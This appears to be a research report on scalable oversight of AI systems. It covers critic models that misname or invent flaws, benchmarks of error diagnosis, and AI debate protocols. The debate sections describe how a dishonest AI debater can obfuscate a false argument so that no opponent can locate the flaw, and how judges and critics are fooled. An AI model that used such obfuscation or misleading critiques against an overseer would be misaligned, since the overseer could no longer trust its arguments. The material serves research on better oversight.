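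Suppose the clinic's AI multiplies correctly this time. It gets 120 tablets in the boxes, 140 in all, and a supply that lasts the full 14 days. The checker passes every step. But the supplier now packs 28 tablets in each box instead of 30, so the clinic really has 132 tablets and will run out on the fourteenth day. The reasoning contains no native error, and so no accumulation error, for the checker to find, and someone has to open a box to discover the shortfall.

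Giving the checker its own sources helps it check some outside premises. Zheng and colleagues describe Med-PRM, a medical process reward model that retrieves medical documents and judges each step against them. Such a checker could catch an AI that misremembered the dosing threshold as 20 ml, because the correct figure is in the guidelines. It could not discover that the kidney test in the record belongs to another patient, because the guidelines do not contain patients' test results and the AI's reasoning from the misfiled test could be valid at every step.

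## Critique models: naming the right flaw

A process reward model can give a step a low score, but the overseer cannot tell from the score what is wrong. A critique model writes out its objection, which the overseer could use to decide whether to look for more evidence or correct the reasoning. However, a critique model can reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason, and an overseer who records only the rejection will not notice.

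### Detecting, locating and explaining an error

Suppose the hospital's AI writes out its reasoning:

1. The patient's kidneys filter 24 ml a minute.
2. The rule halves the dose if the kidneys filter less than 30 ml.
3. The patient therefore needs the full 500 mg.
4. The patient should take this dose twice a day.

The kidney test is recent, and the rule for this drug does not depend on body weight. The error is in step 3, where the AI applies the rule the wrong way round. Three critics might respond as follows:

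| Critique | Detects an error | Locates it | Names the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The dose is unsafe because the kidney test in step 1 is out of date." | Yes | No | No |
| "Step 3 is wrong because nobody recorded the patient's weight." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Step 3 is wrong because 24 is below 30, so the dose should be halved." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three critics correctly reject the answer, so a test that counts only rejections would score them equally. But even if staff repeated the kidney test or weighed the patient, the AI could still apply the rule backwards.

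The objections about the old test and the missing weight are also invented flaws. An invented flaw is easy to overlook when the answer is wrong, because the critique's verdict is still right, but inventing a flaw in a correct answer produces a false alarm.

Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that people caught about 50% more flaws in summaries when they were given AI-written critiques. McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained critics on code in which contractors had planted subtle bugs, and found that the critics also reported bugs that did not exist.

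### Comparing critiques with experts' findings

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight research has tested whether judges reach the right verdict, and much less has tested whether they identify the real problem. To test this, they assembled five datasets of correct and flawed solutions, with experts' notes on the flaws. The datasets cover medicine, science, mathematics, computer code, law and Lojban, an artificial language.

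In the main medical dataset, the flaws were GPT-4's own mistakes on exam questions. Doctors spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. In the science dataset, GPT-4 drafted the flawed solutions, and experts revised most of them to make the errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert.

Each critic had to label a solution "correct" or "flawed" and describe any errors. A Claude Sonnet model then compared the critic's description with the expert's. In science and mathematics, the critic had to identify the first error, so the score covers both the error's location and its cause.

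A longer 2025 version of the paper gives results for individual models. On the 191 science questions, they were:

| Critic | Flawed solutions rejected | Expert's flaw named | Correct solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8% | 53.4% | 62.3% |
| o3-mini | 95.8% | 61.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1% | 65.4% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 41.0% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 31.4% | 45.8% |

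Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected almost every flawed solution, but for at least 42% of them it did so without naming the flaw the expert had identified. It also rejected most of the correct solutions.

Critics were much less likely to invent flaws in medical solutions. None of the five rejected more than 6.5% of the correct ones, but they also accepted more of the flawed ones. Llama rejected only 23.8% of the flawed solutions and named the expert's flaw in 5.0%, so most of its rejections were for some other reason.

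Stronger models did better in the 2026 version, which added o3 and Claude Opus 4. The best critic named the expert's flaw in 80.4% of flawed solutions in medicine, 69.1% in science and 87.4% in mathematics. The science figure is closer to the practical limit than it looks, because o3 agreed with the experts only 78.5% of the time even when Recchia and colleagues gave it both the correct and the flawed solution and asked for the first error. Some disagreements probably reflect unclear boundaries between errors, or a grader that was too strict.

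These scores measure whether a critic found a particular flaw, but not whether it can tell missing evidence from faulty reasoning. The experts' notes cover both false facts and bad inferences, and the published scores do not separate them.

### Correct verdicts with bad reasons

A critic's argument can be faulty even when its verdict is right. Recchia and colleagues tested whether models could identify flaws in arguments about whether a computer program had a bug. The best model identified the flaw in 76.8% of arguments with the wrong verdict, but in only 40.1% of those that had the right verdict and contained a mistake, such as blaming the wrong bug.

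People found this hard too. When the verdict was right, one programmer's account of the mistake matched another's only 26.4% of the time. This makes the reference answers uncertain, but both people and models seem to check an argument less carefully when they agree with its conclusion.

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges reach a correct verdict for the right reason. They gave seven judges pairs of answers to the same question, one correct and one with a planted error. The error could be a made-up fact, a reversed logical relation, an exaggerated claim or a missing qualification. Each judge chose the better answer and explained its choice in a few sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked whether the explanation identified the planted error. Explanations failed if they were too general or named a different error.

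Of the explanations for 700 correct verdicts, 622 (88.9%) passed. A person reviewed all 78 failures and decided that ten had identified the error, which would raise the share to 90.3%. The reviewer could see Claude's decisions, which may have influenced the result.

Most of the failures probably involved exaggerated claims or missing qualifications. Those two types of error made up 79 of the 120 explanations in the reviewer's sample, which combined the 78 failures with 42 passes. The passes were spread roughly evenly across the four types of error, so about 21 of them would have involved these two. That leaves about 58 failures, or three-quarters of the total.

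The 88.9% figure comes from fairly easy cases. The judges saw a correct answer next to the flawed one, so they could look for differences, and most of them chose correctly more than 90% of the time. On a harder set, where at least one judge had made a mistake, the share of correct verdicts with a suitable explanation ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The samples were small, and the plausible range for Gemini's share was 11% to 78%.

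In another hard set, the correct answer also had a minor flaw, and the wrong one had some extra true statements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly in 80.8% of the pairs with a made-up fact but only 36.7% of those with a missing qualification, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 30 pairs had a missing qualification, but five of the seven judges scored below 40% on them. The judges seem to have preferred a fuller answer even when it lacked a condition that mattered.

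An explanation can also be incomplete without containing anything false. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to write explanations of a specified kind. Each model then judged whether its own explanation fitted the description. The scores were adjusted for chance:

adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

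A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The models averaged 0.58 for correct answers with wrong reasons but −0.08 for correct answers with incomplete reasons. If chance agreement was 50% in both tests, the models agreed with themselves about 79% of the time in the first and 46% in the second.

The score may be low because some models failed to write an incomplete explanation in the first place, rather than because they overlooked gaps in their explanations. The test did not check this independently. A high score would not prove accuracy either, since models that agreed with themselves more often across all twelve tests also tended to repeat more of the medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed in a separate dataset. A developer who asks a model to criticise its own work should therefore not treat its agreement with itself as independent evidence.

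### Labelling errors in retrieval systems

Some researchers have directly tested whether automated methods can identify the cause of an error. Retrieval systems, which look up documents before answering, suit these tests because a developer can inspect what each stage passed to the next.

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, define 16 types of error across four stages of such a system: cutting documents into passages, retrieving the passages that seem relevant, reranking them to choose the best, and generating an answer. In one cutting error, the system split a text between a sentence about an "online booking platform" and a sentence about "this user-friendly platform". The model received only the later sentence and could not identify the platform.

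The automatic method receives the correct answer and the passages that support it. It first checks whether enough of those passages reached the model that writes the answer. If so, it attributes the error to generation. If not, it checks whether the reranking stage dropped them, then whether the passages contained the main ideas in the question. Once it has chosen a stage, a language model receives only the material relevant to that stage and names the type of error. The method repeats this labelling ten times and takes the most common label.

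The researchers labelled 377 errors by hand. The method's labels matched theirs on the stage in 57.8% of cases and on the type of error in 40.3%. They also tried several other ways of presenting the material to a language model, and all of them did worse.

The stages correspond only roughly to the two causes of error. Failures in cutting, retrieval and reranking usually leave the model without evidence it needs. Most generation errors are faulty reasoning, such as misreading a passage or adding figures incorrectly. But the generation stage also includes failures to abstain. In one case, which counts as missing evidence by this report's definitions, the documents did not mention whether a company had raised money in December 2018, and the model answered that it had raised none.

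*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) gave each critic the question, the reference answer, the faulty answer and any retrieved documents. The critic then described the most important problem in its own words instead of choosing from a list of causes. Another model compared this description with one written by a person.

GPT-4o's description matched the person's in 66.3% of 297 cases. It matched in 15 of 17 cases in school mathematics, but in only 60 of 112 across the six datasets that used retrieval. Match rates on those six ranged from 19% to 78%, and the largest dataset had only 29 cases.

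Some of the critics' mistakes would lead a developer to fix the wrong problem. In one case, the system cut the answer off at a length limit, but the critics criticized it for leaving out information. In another, the question was ambiguous and both answers were valid, but the critics objected that the supposedly faulty answer lacked the reference's exact wording.

Even when a grader accepts a critique's description of a flaw, that description may not separate missing evidence from faulty reasoning. In one case, a retrieved document wrongly seemed to connect Felipe Calderón, a former president of Mexico, with Nicaragua. GPT-4o's critique attributed the error to the document, while a smaller Qwen model's critique suggested that the answering model had misinterpreted the information. The grader accepted both explanations, although the first points to replacing the document and the second to correcting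 how the model reads it.

### Labelling errors in agents' logs

AI agents carry out tasks over many steps and leave long records. A failed search near the start can lead to a wrong calculation much later, so a critic has to find the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) proposes three ways to do this with a language model. The model can read the whole log at once, go through it one step at a time until it finds a mistake, or repeatedly decide which half of the remaining log contains the mistake. These methods identify the agent and step responsible, but not why the mistake happened.

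*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether critic models can identify both the location and the type of an error. Human annotators marked 841 errors in 148 logs of agents researching questions or fixing software. The best critic at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 11% for getting both location and type right.

TRAIL's labels need some sorting before they can show whether an agent lacked evidence:

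| Error in the log | TRAIL's category | Likely cause in this report's terms |
|---|---|---|
| The agent retrieves poor information | Reasoning | Missing evidence |
| The agent misreads a tool's output | Reasoning | Faulty reasoning |
| The agent invents a tool's output | Reasoning | Either, depending on what it had |
| A file or web page is not found | System execution | Missing evidence |
| The agent receives a false description of a tool | System execution | Missing evidence |

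A developer who counted every "reasoning" label as faulty reasoning would include failed searches in the count. Tool failures also need their own label, because retrieving more documents will not fix a broken connection or supply a missing password.

Newer critics do much better on these logs when they check them in smaller pieces. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using GPT-5.4. When the model read each research log in one pass, 29.2% of the errors it reported were in the right place, and 14.6% had both the right place and the right type. When it checked individual steps and also assessed the agent's work as a whole, those figures rose to 82.3% and 61.6%. On the software logs, the second figure rose from 1.4% to 63.8%.

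With the more detailed method, GPT-5.4 chose the right type for about three-quarters of the errors it located correctly in the research logs, up from half with a single pass. These figures cover only the errors it reported, so missed errors do not lower them. Another model translated the detailed method's findings into TRAIL's labels. The researchers work at Deepchecks, which developed the method.

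One example shows why it is useful to review the log both step by step and as a whole. An agent had to find two numbers in a YouTube video, but it found nothing relevant and made up an answer. The checks on individual steps caught the made-up answer but missed the poor retrieval, while the assessment of the whole run caught both. To see that the searches had failed, a critic had to know what the task required and notice that none of the results supplied it.

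### Choosing between more evidence and better reasoning

The retrieval study by Leung and colleagues gives the clearest indication of whether such labels are accurate enough to choose a remedy. Combining its three earlier stages into one category gives a rough comparison between missing evidence and faulty reasoning:

| | Method blames an earlier stage | Method blames generation |
|---|---|---|
| People blame an earlier stage | 224 | 60 |
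| People blame generation | 31 | 62 |

The method agrees with people in 286 of 377 cases, or 75.9%. But people blamed an earlier stage for 284 of the errors, so a developer who always assumed missing evidence would agree with them 75.3% of the time. If both remedies required equal resources and she could try only one on each answer, the labels would hardly improve her choices.

The labels still contain some information. People agreed with 88% of the labels that attributed an error to a stage before generation, but with only 51% of those that attributed it to generation. The developer could reasonably respond to an earlier-stage label by improving retrieval, but she should check for missing evidence before acting on a generation label.

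Labels can also be more useful for a whole system than for a single answer, because the developer only needs to know which problems are common. Leung and colleagues labelled 832 errors and found that about two-thirds came from cutting up documents, retrieving passages or reranking them. To address those stages, they changed how the system cut up documents and passed more passages to the model. Total errors fell to 534. Errors blamed on the three earlier stages fell from 560 to 246, while those blamed on generation rose from 272 to 288. The researchers did not test whether improving the model's reasoning would have worked as well.

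Critics may be able to do better than these results. Leung and colleagues' method dates from 2025, and the large improvement with GPT-5.4 on agents' logs suggests that both the model and the way it reads the material matter. However, the published overall scores for those logs do not show how often GPT-5.4 confused missing evidence with faulty reasoning.

An overseer can check a critic's claim that a single answer went wrong for lack of evidence by supplying that evidence and rerunning the AI. If the hospital's AI still recommends 500 mg after staff add the patient's weight, a critic that attributed the error to the missing weight probably named the wrong cause, though it was right to reject the dose.

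## Debate when the evidence is hidden from the judge

A critic can blame an error on the wrong cause, and an overseer who reads only the critique may be unable to tell. Debate adds a second AI with a reason to object. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, on the theory that lies are harder to defend than to refute. In most of the early experiments, the debaters had evidence that the judge couldn't see, so the judge could reach a wrong verdict because of missing evidence as well as faulty reasoning.

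### How the experiment works

The questions usually come from QuALITY, a reading test based on long texts, many of them science fiction stories. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used this procedure:

1. The researchers choose a question about a story and offer two answers, the right one and a tempting wrong one.
2. Two copies of an AI model read the whole story, and the researchers assign each copy an answer to defend.
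3. In each of three rounds, both copies write an argument of up to 150 words, which may include quotations. They see each other's arguments only after the round.
4. A program compares each quotation with the story and marks it as verified if the words match exactly.
5. The judge reads the question, the answers and the arguments, but not the story, and chooses an answer.

The stories are fiction, so a judge can't rely on general knowledge. For comparison, the researchers also run consultancy, in which the judge can question a single AI. They run it once for each answer, so the AI argues for the wrong one half the time.

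### What a verified quotation proves

The check proves that the quoted words are in the story, but not that they mean what the debater claims or that the debater included everything important.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes a question about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both sides quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged. One side said the masters were probably bounty hunters, and the other pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This is a strong objection, but no quotation can prove it, so the judge would need the whole story to check it.

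Suppose a doctor has to choose a dose from two AIs' arguments without seeing the patient's record. The AI defending 500 mg could quote a genuine note from two years ago, "kidney function normal". The AI defending 250 mg could answer with this week's test result of 24 ml a minute. Without the second AI, the doctor would choose the wrong dose based on a verified quotation. But if the test result never reached the record, neither AI could quote it. The experiments don't cover this case, because their debaters can always read the full story.

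Khan and colleagues note that without even this limited check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different version of the story. Their AI judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite instructions not to.

### From no gain to large gains

The first experiments found no benefit from adding arguments to quotations. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for each answer and choose supporting quotations. The judges were online workers who had 90 seconds to look at the story. On the half or so of the questions with the most tempting wrong answers, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations added, and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments added.

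One possible reason was that the writers hadn't responded to each other. In the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues added counter-arguments and gave a selected group of judges five minutes per decision. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also had the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference was not statistically significant.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, showed judges only the passages of the story that were quoted to them. The debaters were people, many from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is no clear difference. GPT-4 quoted 127 characters of new material a round, compared with 362 for the human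 debaters.

Khan and colleagues then obtained large gains with AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, then used GPT-4-Turbo again to pick the most persuasive. The judges were people or language models, of which GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer has no opponent, whereas a debater doing so faces one who is equally persuasive.

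The early and later results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments helped judges who already had quotations, while the later studies compared debate with one-sided advice or no help at all. When Khan and colleagues tested the parts separately with a GPT-4-Turbo judge, accuracy was highest with quotations alone, lower with quotations and arguments together, and lowest with arguments alone. In both lines of work, quotations helped and adding arguments to them did not.

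### The same protocols with and without hidden evidence

To find out how much the hidden story matters, one needs to run debates where nothing is hidden as well. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, did this with nine tasks:

| Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|
| QuALITY: long stories | MMLU: exam questions in many subjects |
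| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | TruthfulQA: questions that invite common falsehoods |
| GPQA with an expert's explanation: very hard science questions | GPQA without the explanation |
| | GSM8K: school mathematics |
| | PrOntoQA: logic puzzles |
| | MMMU: college questions with images |

The experiments used 128 questions from each task. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater and consultant, and four models served as judges. Each judge also answered the questions without help. On the three tasks with a hidden article, each judge answered again with access to the article.

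This is how debate compared with those baselines on the text-only tasks:

| Judge | Hidden article: debate vs judge without it | Hidden article: debate vs judge with it | Nothing hidden: debate vs judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Worse | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | Worse | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse | Worse |

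Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read images, and debate made no significant difference for it on the image questions (p = 0.11). Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good.

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges for the tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it was no less capable than the debaters. With GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, debate gave a small advantage or none. These models are all from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show what a current judge could do.

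The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of hiding evidence, because most of the tasks in the two groups also differ in subject. In BoolQ, the judge may already know some of the hidden evidence, since a model may remember facts from the Wikipedia article. GPQA is the closest match because it appears in both groups, but in the hidden-evidence group the debaters also get an expert's explanation of the right answer, which the judge can't see.

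Judges' mistakes suggest that debates fail for different reasons depending on whether evidence is hidden from the judge. When the story was hidden, Khan and colleagues found that human judges erred most often because the debater with the right answer argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates with nothing hidden in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge did not make use of the point.

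### Delivering facts or checking arguments

Giving the judge the article is the same test as rerunning a model with fuller evidence, except that here the model is the overseer. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the best AI judge was wrong 24.4% of the time after a debate and 7.5% of the time with the full article. Supplying the article would therefore reduce the judge's errors by about 70%, so most of the errors that remained after debate were due to evidence the judge lacked.

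The gain from debate may have the same explanation. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time after seeing the decisive passage and 50% of the time otherwise. If debates bring out that passage for 60% of questions, the judge's accuracy will be:

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

Accuracy has risen from 50% to 77%, although the judge has become no better at spotting a bad argument. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) similarly suggest that some of the gain in the earlier studies comes from retrieving evidence, because debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage. In their own experiments, the judge could see the whole problem, and debate helped only some pairs of models.

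Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) interpret the hidden story differently. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, they write that hiding the story forces the judge to rely solely on the quality of the arguments. But the arguments also tell the judge what happens in the story, so a judge could pick the right answer because of one revealing fact in a poor argument.

Later rounds of debate mostly didn't help. Khan and colleagues' AI judges did best after one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect from cutting three rounds to one. If debate worked mainly by exposing bad arguments, one would expect later rounds to help, because that is when debaters can reply to each other.

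*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives a more direct comparison. Its "double consultancy" shows the judge a separate case for each answer, with no replies between them:

| Questions | One consultant | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Debate beat a single consultant by nine percentage points on both the easier and the harder questions. When the judge heard both sides without replies, the gain was 8.7 points on the easier questions and 5.3 on the harder ones. Replies may therefore matter more when a question is hard.

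However, a judge needs to see the decisive passage, and revealing more text doesn't guarantee that. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debaters only 3.5%, yet judges did better with debate. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. A debater with the right answer has a strong incentive to supply that evidence, but in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, this debater didn't use important evidence when it was needed.

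The judge also has to understand what the debaters say. As a judge, Gemma 7B did no better after reading debates about an article it could not see than without help.

### When the overseer cannot read everything

Supporters of debate can reply that future overseers will need it to deliver facts. An AI may base its answer on thousands of documents, and no doctor or engineer will have time to read them all. Michael and colleagues' human judges came within about 8.5 percentage points of the estimated maximum accuracy after seeing 3.5% of the story. If debate could select evidence that well from a much larger collection, it would be useful even without improving the judge's reasoning.

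This is a good reason to value the hidden-story results, but it also makes a judge with no evidence too easy a comparison. Debate should also outperform other ways of delivering evidence, such as a search tool or a list of quotations from each side. Khan and colleagues' judge did better with quotations alone, so an overseer might reasonably ask two opposed AIs for quotations without the speeches. Where the source is short enough to read, the overseer should read it, since even Kenton and colleagues' weakest judge did best with the article.

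The reply also assumes there is a source to quote. Khan and colleagues point out that a model may rely on knowledge from its training, which it can't easily cite. Kenton and colleagues doubt that a quotation checker is a realistic model of how people would oversee a much more capable AI. Such an AI could also reason better than the judge, and quotations don't remove that advantage. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, therefore chose debaters more capable than the judges instead of giving the debaters a text the judges couldn't see.

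### Finding a fair baseline

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the usual comparisons favour debate. A judge who answers alone has less information than one who reads a debate. Consultancy is also a weak baseline because the judge hears only the wrong side half the time. If debate does better, that shows little more than the advantage of always hearing both sides.

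Another problem with letting the consultant choose its own answer is that a judge who believes everything it says will score well without checking anything, because current models are usually right. Kenton and colleagues found signs of this on the hidden-article tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate when it argued unopposed than when it had an opponent. But when it chose the wrong answer, judges were much better at rejecting that answer after a debate than after hearing only Gemini's argument.

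Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how much an AI gains by arguing for the truth. The researchers have the AI argue for the true answer and record the probability that the judge then gives to that answer, p(true). They also have it argue for the false answer and record the probability that the judge gives to that one, p(false). The agent score difference is:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

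The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. In the table, the consultancy figures are the paper's own example of a score, and the others are invented:

| Arrangement | p(true) | p(false) | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge believes whatever the AI argues | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Consultancy | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| Debate | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.39 |

The trusting judge would be right 90% of the time if the AI chose the right answer 90% of the time, but the ASD is zero because the AI would do just as well by lying. A truthful AI is equally convincing in the other two rows, but debate scores higher because the judge is less likely to believe a false answer.

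A small experiment tested the measure on 100 school mathematics questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and versions of Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 as the agents. Some of the agents had a calculator, but the judge did not. The experiment used a squared-error version of the score because the logarithm becomes infinite when a probability is zero. Debate scored highest, while consultancy scored below the judge's unaided opinion. Besides being small, the experiment relied on models lying convincingly when told to.

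The agent score difference makes it easier to compare protocols, but it doesn't distinguish between delivering evidence and checking reasoning. If a debate brings the kidney test to the doctor's attention, she will be less likely to believe an AI that argues for 500 mg, and the score will rise. The score will also rise if she already has the test and the debate helps her see that the AI applied the dosing rule backwards. To tell which happened, researchers would have to give her the full record from the start and see whether the debate still helped.

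## Debate when the judge sees the evidence but reasons less well

If a judge already has the full record, including the kidney test, debate can help her only by making faulty reasoning easier to detect. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested judges who saw all the evidence and found that debate did little to help them detect faulty reasoning. But the theory behind debate is mainly about such judges, and researchers who tested debate in this setting with stronger models in 2026 found larger gains.

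### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A judge who cannot check a long argument may still be able to check one step of it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) therefore has the debaters narrow their disagreement to a single step.

Suppose a stock sheet lists 3, 8, 5, 7, 6, 4, 9 and 2 boxes of a drug on eight shelves. One AI claims the total is 46, and a second AI disputes it. The true total is 44.

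1. The first AI has to give a total for each half of the list. It gives 23 for the first four shelves and 23 for the last four. The judge checks that 23 + 23 = 46.
2. The second AI disputes the last four shelves. The first AI gives 10 for the fifth and sixth shelves and 13 for the seventh and eighth. The judge checks that 10 + 13 = 23.
3. The second AI disputes the last pair. The judge adds 9 and 2, gets 11 instead of 13, and rejects the claim.

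The first AI cannot hide its error, because the totals it gives for the two halves must add up to a wrong total, so at least one of them is wrong at every stage. If it had claimed the correct total, 44, and given honest totals for the halves, the second AI would have had no error to find. The judge does three additions instead of seven. For a list of a million numbers, she would do about 20.

In the formal version, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast program, H. It reads the question q, a statement x from the first debater and a reply y from the second. The first debater can win if

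∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In a debate with one statement and one reply, the first debater can win if there is some statement the judge will accept whatever the reply. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition. If debates can be long enough, they cover every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy rather than a forecast.

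A dispute can also narrow to a question of fact. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes one AI that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer says a certain function returns the wrong value. The writer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer objects to a step that relies on a library of ready-made code. The writer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library.

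If a dispute about a program depends on which version is installed, a judge who can look up the version can settle it quickly without understanding the rest of the program. However well she reasons, she cannot settle it without access to the live system. Irving and colleagues compare such cases to debating whether a coin landed heads when nobody reveals the coin.

Even then, seeing where the debate ended helps the judge identify the cause. The stock dispute ended in a sum she could do herself, so the fault was in the reasoning. The software dispute ended in a fact she has to get from somebody else, so she lacks evidence. This works only if one debater knows or suspects that the claimed fact is wrong. If the hospital's record contains another patient's kidney test and both AIs trust the record, neither will dispute the result. A debate also follows a single line of argument, so if a claim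 has two faults, the judge may learn about only one.

### Separating computation from human judgement

In the original theory of debate, an honest AI might have to do an impossibly large amount of computing to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The protocols are called doubly efficient because the debaters and the judge both have limits on their work.

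The protocols treat an argument as a long computation that sometimes consults an "oracle", which stands for human judgement and other outside information, such as search results or a camera's observations. Most steps follow mechanically from earlier ones. The oracle answers questions that no mechanical rule can, such as how a court would read a clause in a contract.

For a task that takes T steps and S units of memory, one of the protocols has these costs:

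| | Cost grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Work by each debater | T log T |
| Work by the judge | S log T |
| Judge's queries to the oracle | Does not grow |

In the contract example, a human rater would read the same small number of sentences whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies a related measure, the number of bits of the debate that a judge has to read, and finds that it can also be very small.

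The distinction between computation and oracle queries roughly matches the one between inference and evidence, though the oracle also supplies judgements that are not facts. But the proofs treat the oracle's answers as true, so a false answer can lead the protocol to verify a false conclusion.

A second condition, which is hard to meet in practice, is that the debaters must be able to write out an argument so complete that a person with enough time could check every part. For a large program, they would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works.

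### When nobody can find the flaw

The narrowing method fails if the second AI can detect that a claim is false but cannot identify which part is wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

The standard example concerns prime numbers. A fast test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If the number is the product of two very large primes, no known method can find those factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest AI can claim that such a number is prime. To support this, it divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Its opponent has run the fast test and knows that one of these claims is false, but it has to choose a range to dispute and will almost certainly choose one where the claim is true. The dishonest AI then splits that range in the same way.

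The judge sees an opponent that keeps objecting but never produces a factor, which is also what she would see if the claim were true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscated arguments arose on their own in earlier debate experiments, so the problem isn't confined to mathematics.

Their solution, prover-estimator debate, changes the second AI's job. The first AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The second, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach something a person can judge directly.

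Suppose the prover offers four smaller claims, one of them is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each a 75% chance of being true. If the prover says that one of these figures is too low, it scores 1 − 0.75 if the claim is true and 0 − 0.75 if it is false. When it picks at random, its average score is

0.75 × (1 − 0.75) + 0.25 × (0 − 0.75) = 0

The prover also gains nothing on average by saying "too high". It can gain only if it knows something about the smaller claims that the estimator has missed. The estimator can also state that exactly one of the four smaller claims is false, which makes the original claim false. The prover therefore no longer wins with an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

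An honest prover needs two things to win. First, it must know the answer to every smaller claim that comes up. Second, its argument must be stable, meaning that small errors about the smaller claims should not have a large effect on the conclusion. More exactly, if the chance of error in each smaller claim is at most ε, then

P(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

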